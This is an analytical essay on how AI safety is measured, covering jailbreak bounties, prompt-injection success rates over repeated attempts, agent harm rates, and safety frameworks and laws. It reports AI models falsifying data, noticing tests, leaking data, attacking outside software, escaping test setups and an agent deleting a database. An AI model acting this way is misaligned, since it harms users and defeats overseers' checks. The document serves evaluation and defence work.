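Anthropic assumes that someone making a biological or chemical weapon needs many answers, so it has built its safeguards against these weapons around stopping universal jailbreaks, which use one method to get a model to answer many forbidden questions. In a bug bounty that it reported in early 2025, it offered outsiders up to $15,000 for getting a protected Claude model to answer ten forbidden questions with one method. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying, and nobody succeeded. Anthropic then put a refined version of the protected model online for a week in a test with eight levels. Four people passed all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

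The criterion is a worst-instance one, since a single working method would count against the safeguards, but the result measures attackers' effort. If every hour had the same independent chance of success, 3,000 hours without a success would put the rate below about one per 1,000 hours, by the rule of three. Attackers who spent 10,000 hours could still find as many as ten universal jailbreaks. This limit is probably too optimistic, because real attackers learn as they go. The criterion also does not count a method that gets answers to only five of the ten questions, which would matter if five answers were enough.

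OpenAI makes the same assumption about biological weapons. It writes in its system card that it worries less about a single answer getting through one layer of defence, because an attacker would probably need repeated help with many steps. It also concedes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind. It aims to make them slow and difficult to find, so in effect it measures safety by the effort an attacker needs.

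In one part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks, running the tested model alone took an estimated 200,000 hours on data-center chips. OpenAI's searches found new methods that got Astra to help develop cyberattacks, and the company added protections against them. Four outside companies also searched, with more information about the safeguards than a customer would have, and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. Those criteria consider how much forbidden behaviour a method unlocks and how far it degrades the model's abilities. Excluding methods that produce only useless answers is reasonable, but it means the model may still have given forbidden answers in these tests. OpenAI doesn't say how many hours the four companies spent, so readers can't work out even a rough limit like the one for Anthropic's bounty.

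In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute compared the effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Its experts took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first and more than seven hours on the second. They found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested, so a pass-or-fail criterion would have given both models the same result.

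Refusal rates on a fixed list of jailbreaks are easier to produce but harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For its static tests, OpenAI used prompts that other models had written to break earlier OpenAI models, so it expected the older models to do badly. Astra has an advantage because nobody selected the prompts for their ability to break it. OpenAI reduced one source of bias by taking half the prompts from an attacking model that it hadn't used in training.

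A harder OpenAI test lets the attacking model adjust to Astra's replies over several turns. The company reports the share of cases in which Astra resists all n attempts. This is 100% minus the attack success rate for n attempts, so it belongs to the fourth view. These tests leave out the filters that would also check the model's answers in the public product.

### Prompt injection by number of attempts

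Developers report the number of attempts most fully when they test for prompt injection. In OpenAI's own test of instructions hidden in outside material, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79%. The failure rate per attempt fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

Gray Swan, the security company that tested Reflection AI's model, ran a different test with 1,810 attacks from its competitions earlier in 2026. It estimated the chance of at least one success within 1, 10 or 15 attempts. At 15 attempts, the chance was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra, a threefold improvement. The other test showed an eighteenfold improvement, but it used different attacks, so the number of attempts may explain only part of the difference. A customer who expects persistent attackers should still plan around 8.5%, because 0.21% is the success rate for a single attempt.

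Fifteen attempts is also a small number for an automated attacker. Suppose that attempts are independent and that each scenario has a fixed chance of failing. If all of Astra's failures came from 8.5% of the scenarios, which always failed, 100 attempts would still break only 8.5%. If every scenario were equally vulnerable, 100 attempts would break

1 − (1 − 0.085)^(100/15) ≈ 45%.

Any other pattern gives a result between these two, so the published figure leaves a wide range for 100 attempts. An attacker who learns from failures could do better than 45%. The attacks in the test were also older than the model, and nobody had adapted them to it.

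In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the US AI Safety Institute, reported that repeating attempts to hijack agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the average success rate from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attack had a 57% chance of working on each attempt, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded. Some attacks therefore almost never worked, even when repeated, which is closer to the pattern of System B. Testers can use the same method on any model, although these percentages are for an old one.

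Neither an average nor a figure for repeated attempts measures a customer's chance of a breach. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes this point about the 3.77%, which is a share of attacks in OpenAI's test environments. An agent that reads only a company's own documents might never encounter an attack, while one that reads strangers' emails might encounter several a day.

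### Averages over chosen scenarios

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public website launched in December 2026, reports how often AI agents cheat on their tasks, averaged across 25 scenarios. If each scenario counts equally, a score of 4% could come from a model that always cheats in one scenario, like System B, or from one that occasionally cheats in all of them, like System A. The average is based on one run per task and a mix of scenarios that Gray Swan chose, so it would match the failure rate in expected use only if customers' tasks had the same mix.

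OpenAI's tests of agents in simulated offices show how much the mix of tasks can matter. Under the standard instructions about when to ask the user for approval, Astra caused harm, such as an unauthorized purchase or a data leak, 3.0% of the time across all tasks. The rate was 4.5% on tasks that tested for data leaks and zero on those that tested for destructive actions. For a company whose agents mostly handle confidential files, the 4.5% is therefore more relevant than the average. As the highest rate for any type of harm, it is a worst-group score, although OpenAI doesn't present it as one.

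A small change in the instructions can matter more than the choice of tasks. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra hard cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. Estimating the failure rate in actual use would therefore require knowing how carefully customers write their instructions.

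OpenAI came closest to measuring expected use by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, or 0.063% of tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, a million such tasks would produce about 630 flags. OpenAI warns that outside customers use the model differently, so it treats the result mainly as evidence about risk within the company.

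The evaluation company Apollo Research also found a low rate for Astra, which falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra wrote that it might be in a test in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo therefore considers the low rates weak evidence about how Astra would behave elsewhere.

### Reviews and laws

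OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company uses its evidence. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) explains that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before employees can use it outside the research environment, and another before public release. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the standards. The company also searches for the worst instance by having teams of models try to escape from its test environments. It doesn't claim that escape is impossible.

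OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, which is one of the few firm numbers available. Limiting how long a failure lasts helps when harm builds up over minutes or hours. A 35-second response would not have prevented the loss at PocketOS, where an agent deleted the database in nine seconds.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases a goal and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues discussed earlier calculates a yearly risk and compares it with a limit. OpenAI's release rule has no such limit, so two careful reviewers could read the same results and disagree about whether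 the risk is small enough.

In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind names capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection, and runs tests meant to give warning before a model reaches them. Once a model has reached one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case before public release and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The early warning provides a safety margin on capability, but the framework doesn't set a permitted failure rate or a number of attempts that the safeguards must withstand.

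California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) mainly requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and which thresholds they use, and then to follow what they have published. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It sets no maximum probability for such an incident, so a developer that accepted a 1% chance each year and one that accepted 0.001% could both comply.

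The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the EU AI Act, and it requires more. Companies that sign it must define levels of risk in advance, state which levels they accept, and include a safety margin for errors in their tests and safeguards. Each company chooses the size of its margin. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices fit both sets of rules. According to the framework, these practices cover models released to the public, as well as models used only within the company in some cases where those models might evade oversight.

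| Test or rule | Measure used | Attempts or inputs assumed | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical cyber level | Worst instance, for capability | Long runs, often several attempts | How often the model succeeds, and the effect of safeguards |
| UK AI Security Institute's hardest network | Worst instance, for capability | 11 or 12 completed runs on one network | Other networks, active defenders, safeguards |
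| Anthropic's 2025 bug bounty | Worst instance, reported as effort | 183 people, about 3,000 hours | Methods that answer only some questions |
| OpenAI's outside jailbreak tests | Worst instance | Four companies, hours not stated | Jailbreaks below its severity criteria |
| UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak tests | Attacker's effort | Expert time until the first universal jailbreak | Less skilled attackers, and how many would try |
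| Gray Swan's prompt injection test of Astra | Number of attempts | 1, 10 or 15 attempts with existing attacks | Attacks adapted to the model, longer campaigns |
| CAISI's hijacking test | Number of attempts | 1 or 25 attempts | How often agents meet attacks |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker | Average over a chosen mix | 25 scenarios | How common each scenario is in service |
| OpenAI's replay of staff coding | Expected use | 54,218 past tasks, one run each | Outside customers and attackers |
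| OpenAI's safety reviews | None fixed | Chosen by the company | A numerical limit on risk |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Capability level with early warning | Chosen by the company | A permitted failure rate |
| California's SB 53 | None fixed; requires a description | Chosen by the developer | A maximum probability of harm |
| EU code of practice | None fixed; requires risk levels and a margin | Chosen by the developer | The size of the margin |

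None of these tests or rules explicitly uses the worst plausible distribution, although developers could report a worst-group score from results they already have.

### From a benchmark score to a risk

To turn a refusal rate into an estimate of risk, a tester can use the formula that Yu and colleagues propose:

failure rate in use = (1 − refusal rate) × share of queries in that category.

For self-harm, in their example of Claude 3 Haiku, this gives

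(1 − 0.978) × 0.0005 = 0.000011,

or about 11 wrong answers per million queries. The same calculation for all four categories gives:

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of queries | Wrong answers per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

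The estimate counts every wrong answer equally. If one wrong answer about self-harm does as much damage as 1,000 about sexual content, the 11 self-harm failures do more damage than the 9,014 sexual-content failures. Few benchmarks offer a basis for such weights. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

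The refusal rate also has to be measured on typical requests. Error rates from OpenAI's deliberately difficult conversations would overestimate the risk. Leaving out the filters around the model would too, because the filters stop some wrong answers from reaching the user.

How many harmless requests a safeguard refuses for each dangerous one it stops also depends on how common dangerous requests are. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of dangerous biology requests, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%. If 100 of every million biology requests are dangerous, Astra stops about 17 more dangerous requests per million than Sol and refuses about 37,000 more harmless ones. The number of additional harmless refusals is probably lower in practice if the harmless test questions resembled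 dangerous ones more than most real harmless questions do. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm those 17 requests could do.

When attackers can retry, the expected number of successes is roughly the number of goals they pursue times the attack success rate for the number of attempts they can make at each goal. If attackers pursued 1,000 goals like those in Gray Swan's test, with 15 attempts at each, they would achieve about 85 against Astra and 270 against GPT-5.6 Sol. The test measures the success rates, but the number of goals has to come from monitoring the model in use, and that number may rise once a working attack becomes public.
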